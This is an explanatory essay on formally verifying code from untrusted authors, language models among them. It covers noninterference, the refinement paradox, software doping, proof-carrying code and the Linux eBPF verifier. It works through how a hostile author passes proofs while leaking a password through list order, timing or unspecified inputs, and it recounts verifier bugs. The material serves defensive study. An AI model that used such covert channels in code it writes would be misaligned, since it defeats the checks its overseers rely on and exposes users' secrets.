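# Full functional specifications versus narrow security properties for code from untrusted authors

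## What can be proved about code whose author is not trusted

Formal verification means proving, in mathematical logic, that a program has a stated property. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing checks only a sample. Engineers use formal verification mostly where failure has serious consequences. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) notes that the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, requires formal methods at its highest assurance levels.

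Most verified code comes from people who want it to work. The same methods also apply to code from an untrusted author, meaning a person or AI system that may write any program that passes the checks, including a harmful one. The author might be a supplier, a language model, or a stranger whose extension someone downloads. The user can still run such a program if a proof first establishes enough about it, but deciding what counts as enough is difficult.

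### Specifications, implementations and proof obligations

A specification states in formal logic what a program must or must not do, and the implementation is the program itself. Jaeger and Hardin illustrate the difference with the integer square root. The specification requires a whole number r such that r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². For each n, exactly one r satisfies this formula, but the formula doesn't give a method for finding it.

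A firm might want a smaller program that receives a batch of invoices, each with a customer's name and an amount in whole cents, and returns the total. The specification is that, for every batch, the result equals the sum of the amounts. The obvious implementation starts a running total at zero and adds each amount in turn.

To prove that this code meets the specification, the programmer supplies a fact that should hold throughout the loop, namely that after k invoices the running total equals the sum of the first k amounts. A verification tool then generates proof obligations, which are logical statements it must prove before accepting the code. One is that the fact holds before the loop starts, when both sides are zero. Another is that if the fact holds after k invoices, adding the next amount makes it hold after k + 1. The last is that the fact implies the specification once the loop has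 processed the whole batch. A real tool would also require proof that the numbers fit into the machine's memory cells. If totals are stored in cents, a signed 32-bit cell overflows a little above $21.47 million, and a program that ignores this limit returns wrong totals beyond it. The programmer must then either use bigger cells or weaken the specification to cover only totals below the limit.

An implementation refines a specification when the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation. A functional correctness proof is a machine-checked proof that code refines a functional specification, which describes what the program computes. The code can work quite differently from the specification internally. In one of Jaeger and Hardin's examples, the specification describes a system that remembers every number stored in it and returns the largest, while the implementation keeps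 only the largest number so far. Nobody could tell the two apart by using them, so the refinement is valid. Refinement in this standard form covers only a program's inputs and outputs, not its running time or memory use.

### Why a checked proof makes the author irrelevant

Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of the logic. The check doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so a correct proof from a stranger is as good as the same proof from a colleague. To rely on what has been proved, the user doesn't need to read the code or know who wrote it.

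The guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean: the checker, the specification, the compiler and the hardware model. A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler preserved the code's meaning and the processor behaves as the model describes. The logic can also be flawed. Jaeger and Hardin report on an attempt to rebuild the logic of the B method, a verification method used in industry, inside another proof system. The attempt revealed that B's rules could not prove some textbook theorems, which provers for B had been using as extra axioms without anyone noticing. These axioms did not lead to a contradiction, but they could have.

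A contradictory specification is worse, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. If a specification requires some number to equal both 0 and 1, the tool can prove every obligation, and Jaeger and Hardin show that most B tools would mark such a specification "100% proven". The tools don't check whether any value satisfies the specification until somebody writes an implementation, which exposes the contradiction. Some assurance levels of the Common Criteria require a formal security policy but no formal implementation, so the contradiction may never be found.

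When the author is hostile, the checker also needs protection from what it checks. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a machine can check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious class. Code that builds a Lean proof can take arbitrary actions on the user's computer, and a hostile library can change how Lean interprets the text of a theorem. For high-risk cases, the manual therefore recommends that the user write the theorem separately, in a trusted environment. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it, replays it outside the sandbox through Lean's kernel (the part that does the checking), and confirms that the theorem is the one the user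 wrote.

Comparator's entry in Reservoir, Lean's package registry, lists what the user must still trust. The sandbox must have no hole that the submission can exploit, and the kernel must be correct. If the user switches on a second kernel, at least one of the two must be correct. The manual also lists the assumption that the user stated the right theorem, which no tool removes.

### Confinement, noninterference and resource bounds

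A narrow property is a requirement that one can state without knowing what the program is for. Three kinds often come up with untrusted code, and the oldest goes back to a note by Butler Lampson.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a service that somebody else wrote. Even if the customer has blocked all unauthorised access, the service may still fail to perform as advertised or leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad performance "short of program certification", but he noted that wrong outputs at least give the customer evidence for a complaint. A leak generally leaves no sign. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

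Lampson's list of possible leaks is still instructive. The service could store the data until the service's owner next calls it, write a file into the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It could encode the data in the bill. It could open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same files. It could also vary its own load on the machine so that a program running alongside can read the signal from the system's performance. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it, such as the order of a list or the time taken. Noise does not close such a channel, because a sender can encode the data to get through as long as there is any effect at all, though the rate may be very low. Where closing a covert channel is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much it can carry.

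Later writers used Lampson's word "confinement" for weaker requirements, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) observe in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, and a weaker sense is more useful for comparing proofs. In that sense, a program is confined if it can read, write and call only what its user has given it. A confined invoice program reads the batch, writes the total, and touches no other file, memory or network connection. This prevents it from leaking data through the files and messages Lampson described, but doesn't restrict what it encodes in the total.

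Noninterference addresses that gap. It is the property that changing secret inputs never changes what a given observer can see. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, first defined it for a machine with several users who issue commands. Take any sequence of commands, delete every command that came from one group of users, and run both versions. If a second group always sees the same output either way, the first group does not interfere with the second. For a program C that starts from a state s containing both secret and public data, the usual form compares two runs that differ only in their secrets. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

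for all s, s′: public(s) = public(s′) ⇒ seen(C, s) = seen(C, s′)

Here public(s) is the part of the starting state that is not secret, and seen(C, s) is what the observer sees when C runs from s. Suppose the customers' names are secret, the amounts are public, and the observer sees the total. The invoice program satisfies noninterference if changing the names in the batch, but not the amounts, never changes the total.

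The definition has to mention two runs because one run cannot show the leak. Sabelfeld and Myers discuss a program that sets a public variable to 1 if a secret bit is 1, and otherwise does nothing. If the variable and the secret bit both start at 0, the program never writes to the variable, and a complete log of its actions contains no offending step. Yet an observer who finds the variable still at 0 has learned the secret, because a secret bit of 1 would have changed it to 1. Confinement can be checked without comparing runs, because each read, write or call either stays within what the user gave the program or goes outside it, and a single run with one illegal access disproves confinement.

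In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) turned this contrast into a general theory. They call a requirement on individual runs, such as access control, a trace property, and a requirement on the whole set of runs, such as noninterference, a hyperproperty. Refinement can only remove behaviours, so a trace property proved of an abstract design also holds for any code that refines the design. A rule that relates runs to one another can fail after refinement. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system free to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret, so the system satisfies a policy that outputs be independent of secrets. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement of this system, but it violates the policy.

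Noninterference also depends on who is looking. Sabelfeld and Myers give the case of a smart card, which draws its power from the terminal it sits in, so that a hostile terminal can measure the power it uses. A program might keep a secret from an observer who sees only its output and give it away to one with a clock or a power meter. (Their survey is mainly about type systems that reject leaking programs before they run.)

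Finally, a resource bound is a proved upper limit on the time, memory or other resources a program uses. For the invoice program, it might be one second for any batch of up to 10,000 invoices. This is again a property of single runs, since one run over the limit violates it. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on the average response time over all possible runs is different, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on all the others.

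### What "functionally correct" can mean

People use "functionally correct" for at least three different achievements. The weakest is meeting a loose specification, which allows several results or leaves some inputs open. For example, "the result is within one cent of the sum of the amounts" allows several results, and "the result equals the sum if the sum fits in a 32-bit cell" leaves larger sums open. A full specification allows exactly one observable result for every input and state, so whether a specification is full depends on what counts as observable. If only the returned number counts, "the result equals the sum of the amounts" is a full specification of input and output. If the observer can also measure time, a full specification must also fix when the number appears.

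Meeting the full specification does not imply satisfying the narrow properties, or the reverse, as two bad versions of the invoice program show. One version ignores the batch and immediately returns 0. It satisfies every narrow property, because it reads nothing it should not, its output cannot depend on anybody's name, and it finishes well within the second, but it is useless to the firm. The other version returns the exact total after an hour of unrelated computing. It meets the full specification of input and output but takes 3,600 times as long as the resource bound allows.

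Full functional specifications and narrow security properties can overlap. If a program totals a batch of customer records and its specification says the returned number depends only on the amounts, the customers' names cannot affect that number, and an observer who sees only the number learns nothing about the names. Noninterference then follows from the functional proof. It would not follow if the specification required the program to print the names. The functional proof also does not rule out a version that sends the whole batch to the author before returning the right total, unless the specification counts network traffic among the observable results.

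A program can meet the full specification of input and output, along with the one-second bound, and still leak secrets through when it finishes. An observer whose clock is accurate to a millisecond can distinguish about a thousand finishing times, which is enough to convey roughly ten bits of secret information per run. Jaeger and Hardin construct a program of this type, a valid refinement that returns the right answer after a delay that depends on a secret. Preventing the leak requires either a specification that fixes the running time exactly or a proof of noninterference against an observer with a clock. Such a proof would let the running time vary with, say, the number of invoices but not with the names.

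### Careless and hostile authors

None of these gaps matters much if the author is merely careless. Jaeger and Hardin distinguish safety, which limits the consequences of random events and deals in probabilities, from security, which deals with malicious actions. If a program has an accidental defect that shows on one input in 2⁶⁴, probably nobody will ever meet it, but an author who planted the defect knows the input. Under the specification that allows an error of one cent, a careless author's program rounds arbitrarily and the firm loses a cent here and there. An untrusted author can exploit the same allowance, because any three neighbouring whole numbers include both an even and an odd one. The program can return an even total whenever a certain customer appears in the batch and an odd total otherwise, so anyone who sees the total learns whether the firm deals with that customer. Every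 answer is within the specification, so the program can still be proved correct and passes any test against the specification. The only safe assumption about an untrusted author's program is therefore that it does the worst thing the specification allows, whereas for a careless author one can ask what the program will probably do.

That assumption favours proving more, but someone has to write the full specification. For a messy real application, the specification is often harder and longer to write than the program, according to *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 essay on the website of Imperial College London's computing department. Once written, it becomes part of the trusted base. Narrow properties are short, and the same few can apply to thousands of unrelated programs, including the one that always returns 0. How much must a user have proved about a program before running it without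 trusting whoever, or whatever, wrote it?

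## A proved account-listing program that leaks a password

Jaeger and Hardin imagine a malicious developer who must deliver a machine-checked proof along with the code, and who looks for whatever harm the specification still allows. Their main example is a login manager written in B that tracks the existing accounts, the account currently logged in, and each account's password. The passwords are confidential, but the specification expresses this only indirectly, by making login the only operation whose description depends on them.

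Another operation returns the existing accounts to anyone who has logged in. The accounts form a set, which has no order, but a program has to return them as a list. B does not let a developer change the type of a result between specification and implementation, so the specification already describes a list. It requires the list to contain the same accounts as the set and to have as many entries as the set has members, so each account appears exactly once. It does not constrain the order.

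The malicious implementation sorts the accounts and compares the administrator's password with *guess*, a value the developer controls. If the password comes before *guess* in sorted order, the program returns the sorted list. Otherwise it returns the list in reverse. Both lists contain each account once, so the refinement proof succeeds regardless of how the program chooses between them.

Confinement would not have prevented this leak, because the login manager must be allowed to read the passwords to do its job. Jaeger and Hardin point out that even a trusted operating system guarding the memory that holds the passwords cannot guarantee their confidentiality unless something also controls which results depend on them.

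### How fast the password gets out

Suppose the administrator's password consists of eight characters, chosen at random from the 94 visible characters on a standard keyboard. The number of possible passwords is

94⁸ = 6,095,689,385,410,816 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁵

Guessing passwords at the login prompt would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts on average. An accomplice with an ordinary account can find the password much faster by repeatedly requesting the list of accounts. If *guess* starts as the middle password, the direction of the list shows which half contains the real one. After each call, *guess* moves to the middle of the remaining half. Since 94⁸ is between 2⁵² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁵ and 2⁵³ ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁵, 53 calls are always enough. The program can update *guess* itself, so the accomplice only has to read the lists. The trick needs at least two accounts, because a list of one looks the same in both directions.

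Two orderings are a small part of what the specification allows, however. A list of n accounts has n! possible orderings, and the developer can use all of them. To do this with 18 accounts, number the passwords from 0 upwards and divide the number of the real one by 17!. The quotient lies between 0 and 17 and determines which account comes first. Dividing the remainder by 16! determines which of the other 17 accounts comes second, and so on down the list. Two passwords never produce the same ordering as long as there are at least as many orderings as passwords, and

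18! = 6,402,373,705,728,000 > 94⁸

Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it and read the whole password from a single list. Seventeen accounts would not be enough, because they can be ordered in only 17!, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁴, ways.

| Accounts | Possible orderings | Bits per list | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 53 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 28.8 | 2 |
| 18 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 52.5 | 1 |

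With five accounts, each list can give away one character, since 120 is more than 94.

The table follows a rule that McIver and Morgan derive from Shannon's information theory in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (2003). If a program may freely choose a visible value, the most it can leak through one choice, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible secrets or of the number of values it may choose from, whichever is smaller. The rule can therefore measure how loose a specification is. The invoice program's one-cent tolerance permits three totals, so the program can leak at most about 1.6 bits per batch through its choice of total.

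A real login manager would probably store a hash of each password, a fixed-length scrambled value that is hard to reverse. The same program would then leak the hash, since one list of 58 accounts has room for 256 bits, but the accomplice would still have to work back from the hash to the password. Hashes are also awkward to specify. Cryptographers want it to be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. Jaeger and Hardin warn that a naive translation into logic requires that no two inputs share a hash, which is impossible because there are infinitely many inputs and only finitely many hashes. The specification would then contradict itself, and the malicious developer could prove anything from it.

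### Repairing the specification

The obvious fix is a full specification that requires the list to be in ascending order. Each set of accounts then has exactly one correct list, so the order can't convey anything else. Jaeger and Hardin agree that this works in principle but call it impractical. It is an indirect way to protect a password. B and most of the other languages they consider can't express the requirement that a specification be complete. Completeness is also undecidable in general, so no tool can find every gap. A complete specification can also become incomplete when the developer chooses a concrete representation for the data, such as an ordered structure in place of a set.

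Another of their examples, in the proof assistant Coq, specifies a type with two values, true and false, and a function from that type to itself, whose behaviour is left open. An honest developer would pick one of the four possible functions: always true, always false, unchanged, or negated. The malicious developer represents false by any even number and true by any odd number, then writes a function that returns true for 2 and false for 4, although both numbers represent false. The specification allows this because it doesn't require equivalent inputs to give equivalent results. The developer can therefore store information in the choice between equivalent numbers and use it to switch the function's behaviour.

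These objections don't seem decisive for a single operation. A specification that requires a sorted list without duplicates clearly allows only one output, and sorting takes little computation. The objections matter more for a whole system, where somebody has to find every place the specification allows more than one output before the developer does.

Jaeger and Hardin also try a repair that leaves the order open but stops it from varying with the password. The new specification introduces a constant function from sets of accounts to lists, and the operation must return the value of this function for the current accounts. The developer may choose a strange order, but the same accounts always produce the same list. (The user would have to keep the condition that each account appears once, since otherwise a function that always returns the empty list would do.)

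The returned list is now safe, but B still accepts a program that waits 10 units of time if the password comes before *guess* and 20 units otherwise, and then returns the correct list. Each call reveals one bit, so the accomplice again needs 53 calls, or six if a clock can distinguish a thousand finishing times. The sorted-order specification has the same weakness unless it also fixes the running time, as the specifications in some proofs about hardware security modules do.

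The same program also leaks the password by writing an encoded copy into the output variable, then overwriting it with the correct list before the operation ends. Anyone who can read the variable in the meantime gets the whole password at once. Refinement in B ignores such temporary states, which can also defeat requirements unrelated to secrecy. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock with two doors and an invariant (a condition that every operation must preserve) that the doors are never both open. In the malicious version, the operation that opens the first door also checks a trigger condition. If the condition holds, the operation opens the second door, waits, and locks it again. The proof succeeds because the invariant only has to hold between operations. The developer can choose a trigger that is unlikely to occur during tests.

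Another possible repair is a specification under which every ordering of the accounts is equally likely, whatever the password. An implementation may resolve a free choice in any way, but it must preserve the probabilities of a random choice. McIver and Morgan observe that the only valid refinement of a fair coin flip is the coin flip itself. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) gives a two-line example in which copying a secret bit into a public one is a valid refinement of a free choice of the public bit, but not of a random one. With such a specification, the developer would have to prove a statement about probabilities, and the user would have to trust the source of the random numbers, since a developer who controls it can predict or bias the order.

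### What noninterference would have required

None of these repairs states the actual requirement, which is that the list must not depend on the password. Noninterference does. Let list(a, g, p) be what the program returns when the set of accounts is a, the value of *guess* is g and the administrator's password is p. The requirement is:

for all a, g, p, p′: list(a, g, p) = list(a, g, p′)

The original malicious program fails the requirement whenever p comes before g and p′ does not, because the two lists are then in opposite orders. The sorted version passes, as does any other program whose order depends only on the accounts, so nobody has to decide which order is correct. To catch the version that waits, the requirement must also compare running times.

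The formula treats *guess* as public, but if the program updates it after each comparison, its value depends on the password. The proof must then cover whole sequences of calls, starting from states that differ only in their passwords.

Noninterference can't apply to the whole login manager either. A login operation has to reveal whether the password somebody typed was correct, so two runs with different stored passwords must sometimes look different. The proof needs an exception that states exactly what this operation may reveal. To that extent the user is writing functional specification again, though only for one operation. Jaeger and Hardin recommend complementing refinement with noninterference or a similar analysis of dependencies, and with ordinary code analysis.

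### Inputs that the specification leaves open

The account list leaks because the specification permits several results for the same input. A specification can also leave the result for some inputs unrestricted, which can be worse. Jaeger and Hardin consider a function that returns the first element of a list of numbers. One specification requires the caller to prove that the list is not empty, and another accepts any list but restricts the result only when the list has an element. The proof requirement prevents the first function from being applied to an empty list within Coq, but Coq discards proofs when it turns a verified function into a program. Both specifications therefore permit the same executable code, which returns the first element of a non-empty list and a secret of the developer's choice for an empty one. Any unverified program that calls this code with an empty list receives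 the secret.

Their file manager has a read operation whose specification seems to describe only reading. Its precondition is that the file exists, and it returns the file's contents if the user has permission and an empty value otherwise. In B, an operation guarantees nothing when its precondition is false. The malicious version responds to a request for a missing file by creating a new file that contains a secret and that only one user, invented by the developer, may read. It doesn't add the file to the system's count of files, so the file is practically invisible. It can also return the empty value to make the call look harmless.

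B requires a proof that the precondition holds wherever other verified B code calls the operation, but callers outside B don't have to prove this. Types also go unenforced outside the model. Jaeger and Hardin summarise a known attack on PKCS#11, a standard interface for devices that hold cryptographic keys. The device never discloses a key, but it can export one key encrypted under another, and it can decrypt messages. In a model that gives encrypted keys and encrypted messages different types, one can prove that no sequence of calls reveals a key. On the real device both are strings of bits, so an attacker can export a key and ask the device to decrypt the result as though it were a message.

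The file manager's specification is easy to fix. Replacing the precondition with a test inside the operation makes the specification cover every case, because in B a test without an alternative branch requires the program to do nothing when the test fails. Confinement would also help here, though it would not help with the account list. A function that can read only the list it receives has no secret to return, and a read operation without write access cannot create a file.

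### The refinement paradox

The account-listing program exploits the fact that an implementation can correctly refine a specification without inheriting its information-flow security, which is usually called the refinement paradox. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) both cite a 1989 paper by Jacob that showed this. In Jaeger and Hardin's smallest example, the specification describes an operation that may return either true or false. One valid implementation stores a private key and returns its bits one at a time, so 256 calls reveal a 256-bit key.

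Safety properties, such as "the program never writes to the network", don't have this problem. They are trace properties in Clarkson and Schneider's sense, so they survive refinement. (The airlock is no exception, because the behaviours that B compares do not include the moment when both doors are open.)

Confidentiality requires that, whatever an observer sees, the system could have produced the same view with a different secret. Removing behaviours can remove these alternatives. Mantel gives the example of a system with two public events, A and B, and one secret event, S. Each can happen at most once, in any order, and the observer sees only A and B. Suppose a designer then allows B only after A or S. An honest developer could easily make this change, which is a valid refinement, but anyone who sees B without first seeing A now knows that S has happened.

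Some researchers dispute that there is a paradox. McIver and Morgan remark that refinement doesn't preserve speed either, and nobody finds that puzzling. They also quote the computer scientist A. W. Roscoe, who blamed the specification and thought it takes "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. On this view the account-listing specification was never secure, because it permitted the leaking program. Roscoe's view is more useful when the author is untrusted, since the user has to assume the worst program that the specification permits.

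One solution is to specify fully what the observer can see, so that refinement has no visible choices to remove, and to leave everything else loose. Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf took this approach in *Non-interference through Determinism* (1994), and it remains common. The method in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) still excludes free choices visible to the observer. The paper argues that this restriction is acceptable in practice, citing successful proofs about several systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel.

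The alternative is to change what counts as a refinement. Mantel defines operations that remove behaviours from a design and make any further changes needed to keep it secure. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) tracks the set of values that a hidden variable might have, given everything an observer has seen. A refinement must not remove any values from this set. For the account list, the set starts with 6.1 × 10¹⁵ passwords. The specification leaves it unchanged, but the malicious program halves it at the first call, so the program is not a valid refinement. Morgan argues that a workable theory of this kind must assume an observer who remembers earlier values of visible variables and can tell which branch of the program ran. Under these assumptions, his rule also rejects the version that briefly puts the password in the output variable. It rejects the version that waits for 10 or 20 units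 too, because the password determines which branch runs. It would not catch a delay computed from the password in a single step, because the theory doesn't model time.

Tool support for this approach has been modest. Hoang et al. built Morgan's rules into Rodin, a verification tool, and used it to prove small examples. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) extends Morgan's solution from sequential programs to models of organisations with people and policies, and still describes preserving noninterference under refinement as an old and difficult problem.

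### Defining a clean program without specifying it

All of these methods start from a specification, which may be unavailable if the manufacturer wrote it and keeps it private. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, try to define misbehaviour without one. They use "software doping" for hidden functionality that a manufacturer includes on purpose, to favour somebody against the interest of society or the user. Their examples include a printer that refuses compatible cartridges from other makers, and Volkswagen diesel software that controlled emissions properly only in conditions resembling the official laboratory test. The formal definitions leave out intention because it is hard to establish.

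The simplest definition treats a program S as a function of a parameter p, such as the brand of cartridge, and an input i, such as a document. A contract lists the parameters that should make no difference (all compatible cartridges) and the standard inputs. The program is clean if, for any two such parameters p and p′ and any standard input i,

S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

Nobody has to describe what a correct printout looks like. The definition also covers the account-listing program, provided that the contract treats the administrator's password as a parameter that should not affect the output. The same accounts then give different lists for different passwords, so the program is doped. This use of the definition is a form of noninterference, which D'Argenio and colleagues check by joining the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables. This technique, from information-flow research, turns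 a statement about two runs into a statement about one run of the longer program.

The definition catches only what the contract covers, so a contract about cartridges does not protect passwords. A leak through running time counts only if time is one of the outputs. The definition also accepts any behaviour on non-standard inputs. If the contract doesn't include the empty list, the function that returns a secret for it counts as clean. A cheating engine controller also counts as clean if the standard inputs are the test conditions.

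D'Argenio and colleagues therefore add a stricter definition, robust cleanness, which requires inputs close to a standard input to give outputs close to the standard output. Their toy engine has a throttle that goes up to 2, but the official test covers only values up to 1. Emissions equal the cube of the throttle divided by twice the dose of a cleaning fluid. The honest controller sets the dose to the square of the throttle, so emissions are half the throttle value and never exceed 1. The cheating controller does the same within the test range but sets the dose equal to the throttle beyond it, so emissions reach 2 at full throttle. If inputs up to 2 apart count as close and outputs may differ by at most 1, the honest controller passes and the cheating one fails, because its emissions at full throttle exceed those at very low throttle by almost 2.

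Such a tolerance makes sense for exhaust gases, where a small difference does little harm, but for secrets it allows the leak again. If the contract counts two orderings of the same accounts as close, the order can again depend on the password.

To test the definitions, D'Argenio and colleagues ran a model checker (a program that examines every reachable state of a finite model) on versions of the two controllers that run in a loop. Checking took under two seconds with emissions in steps of 0.05 and up to about 100 seconds in steps of 0.00625. The controllers are only a few lines long, and the researchers acknowledge that the technique's complexity seriously limits its use. The most general definition also covers inputs far from the standard ones, such as those from a car climbing a steep mountain. For these inputs, it requires only that small changes in input cause small changes in output.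 The researchers had not yet explored how to verify that part.

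## Packet filters and Linux kernel extensions checked for memory safety and running time

Operating systems have long run small programs from outside authors in their kernel, the part that controls memory and hardware. One common kind is the packet filter, which examines each incoming network packet and determines whether an application should receive it. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, but a stray write there can corrupt any program on the machine. A kernel usually requires much less of such code than a login manager's specification would. The filter must stay within its own memory and finish, but it can select packets by any rule.

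### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the supplier of a program should attach a proof that it is safe. They called this approach proof-carrying code, and some proponents of provably safe AI now treat it as a model. The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy, which contains rules for turning any program into a proof obligation, the axioms a proof may use, and a precondition stating what the kernel guarantees when it calls the program.

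Their first example is a kernel table with one entry per process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. The process may read both but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the tag's address in register r0 (registers are the processor's own storage cells) and runs code that the process supplied. The main part of the precondition is:

readable(r0) ∧ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

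The supplied program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. To compute the obligation, the kernel starts at the last instruction and works backwards. A load from an address adds the condition that the address is readable, and a store adds the condition that it is writable. An arithmetic instruction adds no condition, but the kernel substitutes its result into the conditions collected so far. At a branch, the conditions from each side apply only if the program takes that side. For this program, the precondition must imply:

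readable(r0 + 8) ∧ readable(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

The term r0 + 8 − 8 appears because the program finds the tag by stepping back from the data word. The supplier proves the implication and sends the proof with the machine code. The kernel recomputes the obligation from the code it received, then checks that the proof establishes it. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C.

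"Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking" (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a policy that lets a packet filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, write only to the scratch memory, and jump only forwards. A program without backward jumps has no loops, so it always finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and timed them on a 175 MHz processor.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
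|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Finding a proof took five to ten seconds, and the prover sometimes needed the programmer to supply a fact about arithmetic. Once their proofs were checked, the filters ran with no further safety checks. The standard alternative at the time, the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), interpreted each filter and checked every memory access at run time, which made it about ten times slower. Compared with BPF, the TCP filter saved enough time to make up for checking its proof after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the measured network. Compared with software fault isolation, which inserts checks before a program's memory operations, it took 28,000 packets.

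Necula and Lee also proved the safety of a 39-instruction checksum routine, whose binary was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. This proof was harder because the routine contained a loop, and they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered generating such invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs. They left guarantees about resource use to later work.

### How the Linux verifier examines a program

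Linux lets users load extensions for networking, monitoring and security written for eBPF, an extended successor to BPF. A kernel component called the verifier analyses the program's bytecode (instructions for a simple abstract machine with eleven 64-bit registers) without needing a proof from the program's author. A compiler then translates the bytecode into machine code.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier follows every path through the program from the first instruction and records a type for each register. The type shows whether the register is unwritten, holds a number, or holds a pointer to a particular kind of memory, such as the packet. The program may not read an unwritten register, and it can access memory only through a pointer of a suitable type, within that memory's bounds. Adding two pointers gives a plain number, which the program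 cannot use as an address.

The verifier also tracks the possible values of numbers. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) lists five descriptions that the verifier keeps for each register. Four are intervals, for the signed and unsigned readings of the full 64 bits and of the lower 32. The fifth marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, a byte loaded from a packet lies between 0 and 255. After multiplication by 14, it is at most 3,570 and its last bit is 0. Tests in the program narrow the range further. If the program checks whether a number exceeds 8, the minimum becomes 9 on the branch where it does, and the maximum becomes 8 on the other.

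A program may call only certain kernel functions, known as helpers and kfuncs, and the list depends on its type. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, tracing programs have a helper that reads arbitrary kernel memory, while networking programs do not. The verifier checks the arguments of each call. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) adds that a program must release all the memory, locks and references it acquires. Together, these rules confine a program and partly govern its use of shared resources.

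The verifier rejects a program if it has analysed a million instructions, counted over all paths, without finishing. A typical x86 machine analyses that many in about a tenth of a second, according to the commit that raised the limit, *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*. To save work, the verifier abandons a path when an earlier, accepted state at the same instruction covers the current state. The verifier has accepted bounded loops since 2019, as the Linux news site LWN reports, though the kernel's documentation still describes loops as forbidden. It analyses them one iteration at a time, so a long loop can exhaust the limit. A program can avoid this by calling bpf_loop, a kernel helper that runs a given function a given number of times.

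The filter below, adapted from an example in the documentation, drops every packet from address A. It is meant to run at a point in the kernel where returning 0 in r0 lets the packet through and returning 2 drops it.

| | Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r4 = end of packet | r4 marks the packet's end |
| 2 | r3 = start of packet | r3 points to the packet, with no bytes yet safe to read |
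| 3 | r0 = 0 | r0 is the number 0 |
| 4 | r5 = r3 | r5 points to the same place as r3 |
| 5 | r5 = r5 + 30 | r5 points 30 bytes further on |
| 6 | if r5 > r4, go to 10 | otherwise, 30 bytes from r3 are safe to read |
| 7 | r2 = four bytes at r3 + 26 | r2 is a number from 0 to 2³² − 1 |
| 8 | if r2 ≠ A, go to 10 | otherwise, r2 is exactly A |
| 9 | r0 = 2 | r0 is the number 2 |
| 10 | exit | r0 holds a number on every path |

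In an ordinary IPv4 packet on an Ethernet network, bytes 26 to 29 (counting from 0) contain the sender's address. The verifier accepts the load in line 7 because line 6 has sent all packets shorter than 30 bytes to the exit. If line 5 had 29 instead of 30, the last byte of the load would lie outside the proved range, and the verifier would reject the program. The filter has three paths, and the verifier analyses at most twelve instructions to cover them.

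### Unsafe programs that the verifier accepted

The verifier is part of the trusted base, and it is large and changes often. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) reports 22 bugs in the verifier and 18 in helpers, found by searching Linux's commit logs for security-related fixes to eBPF in 2021 and 2022. In one case, a missing check on pointer values let unprivileged users compute forbidden addresses, read and write arbitrary kernel memory, and eventually take control of the system.

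Even a perfect verifier would not have been enough to protect the kernel, because an accepted program runs alongside much unverified code. A bug in the compiler that translates bytecode let accepted programs hijack the kernel's control flow. Helpers are ordinary kernel functions, and the verifier checks the arguments a program passes to them but not what they do. Jia and colleagues wrote a program that passed a helper an argument containing a null pointer. The verifier accepted the program because it did not check the argument's contents, and the kernel crashed. The same bug also allowed arbitrary reads of kernel memory.

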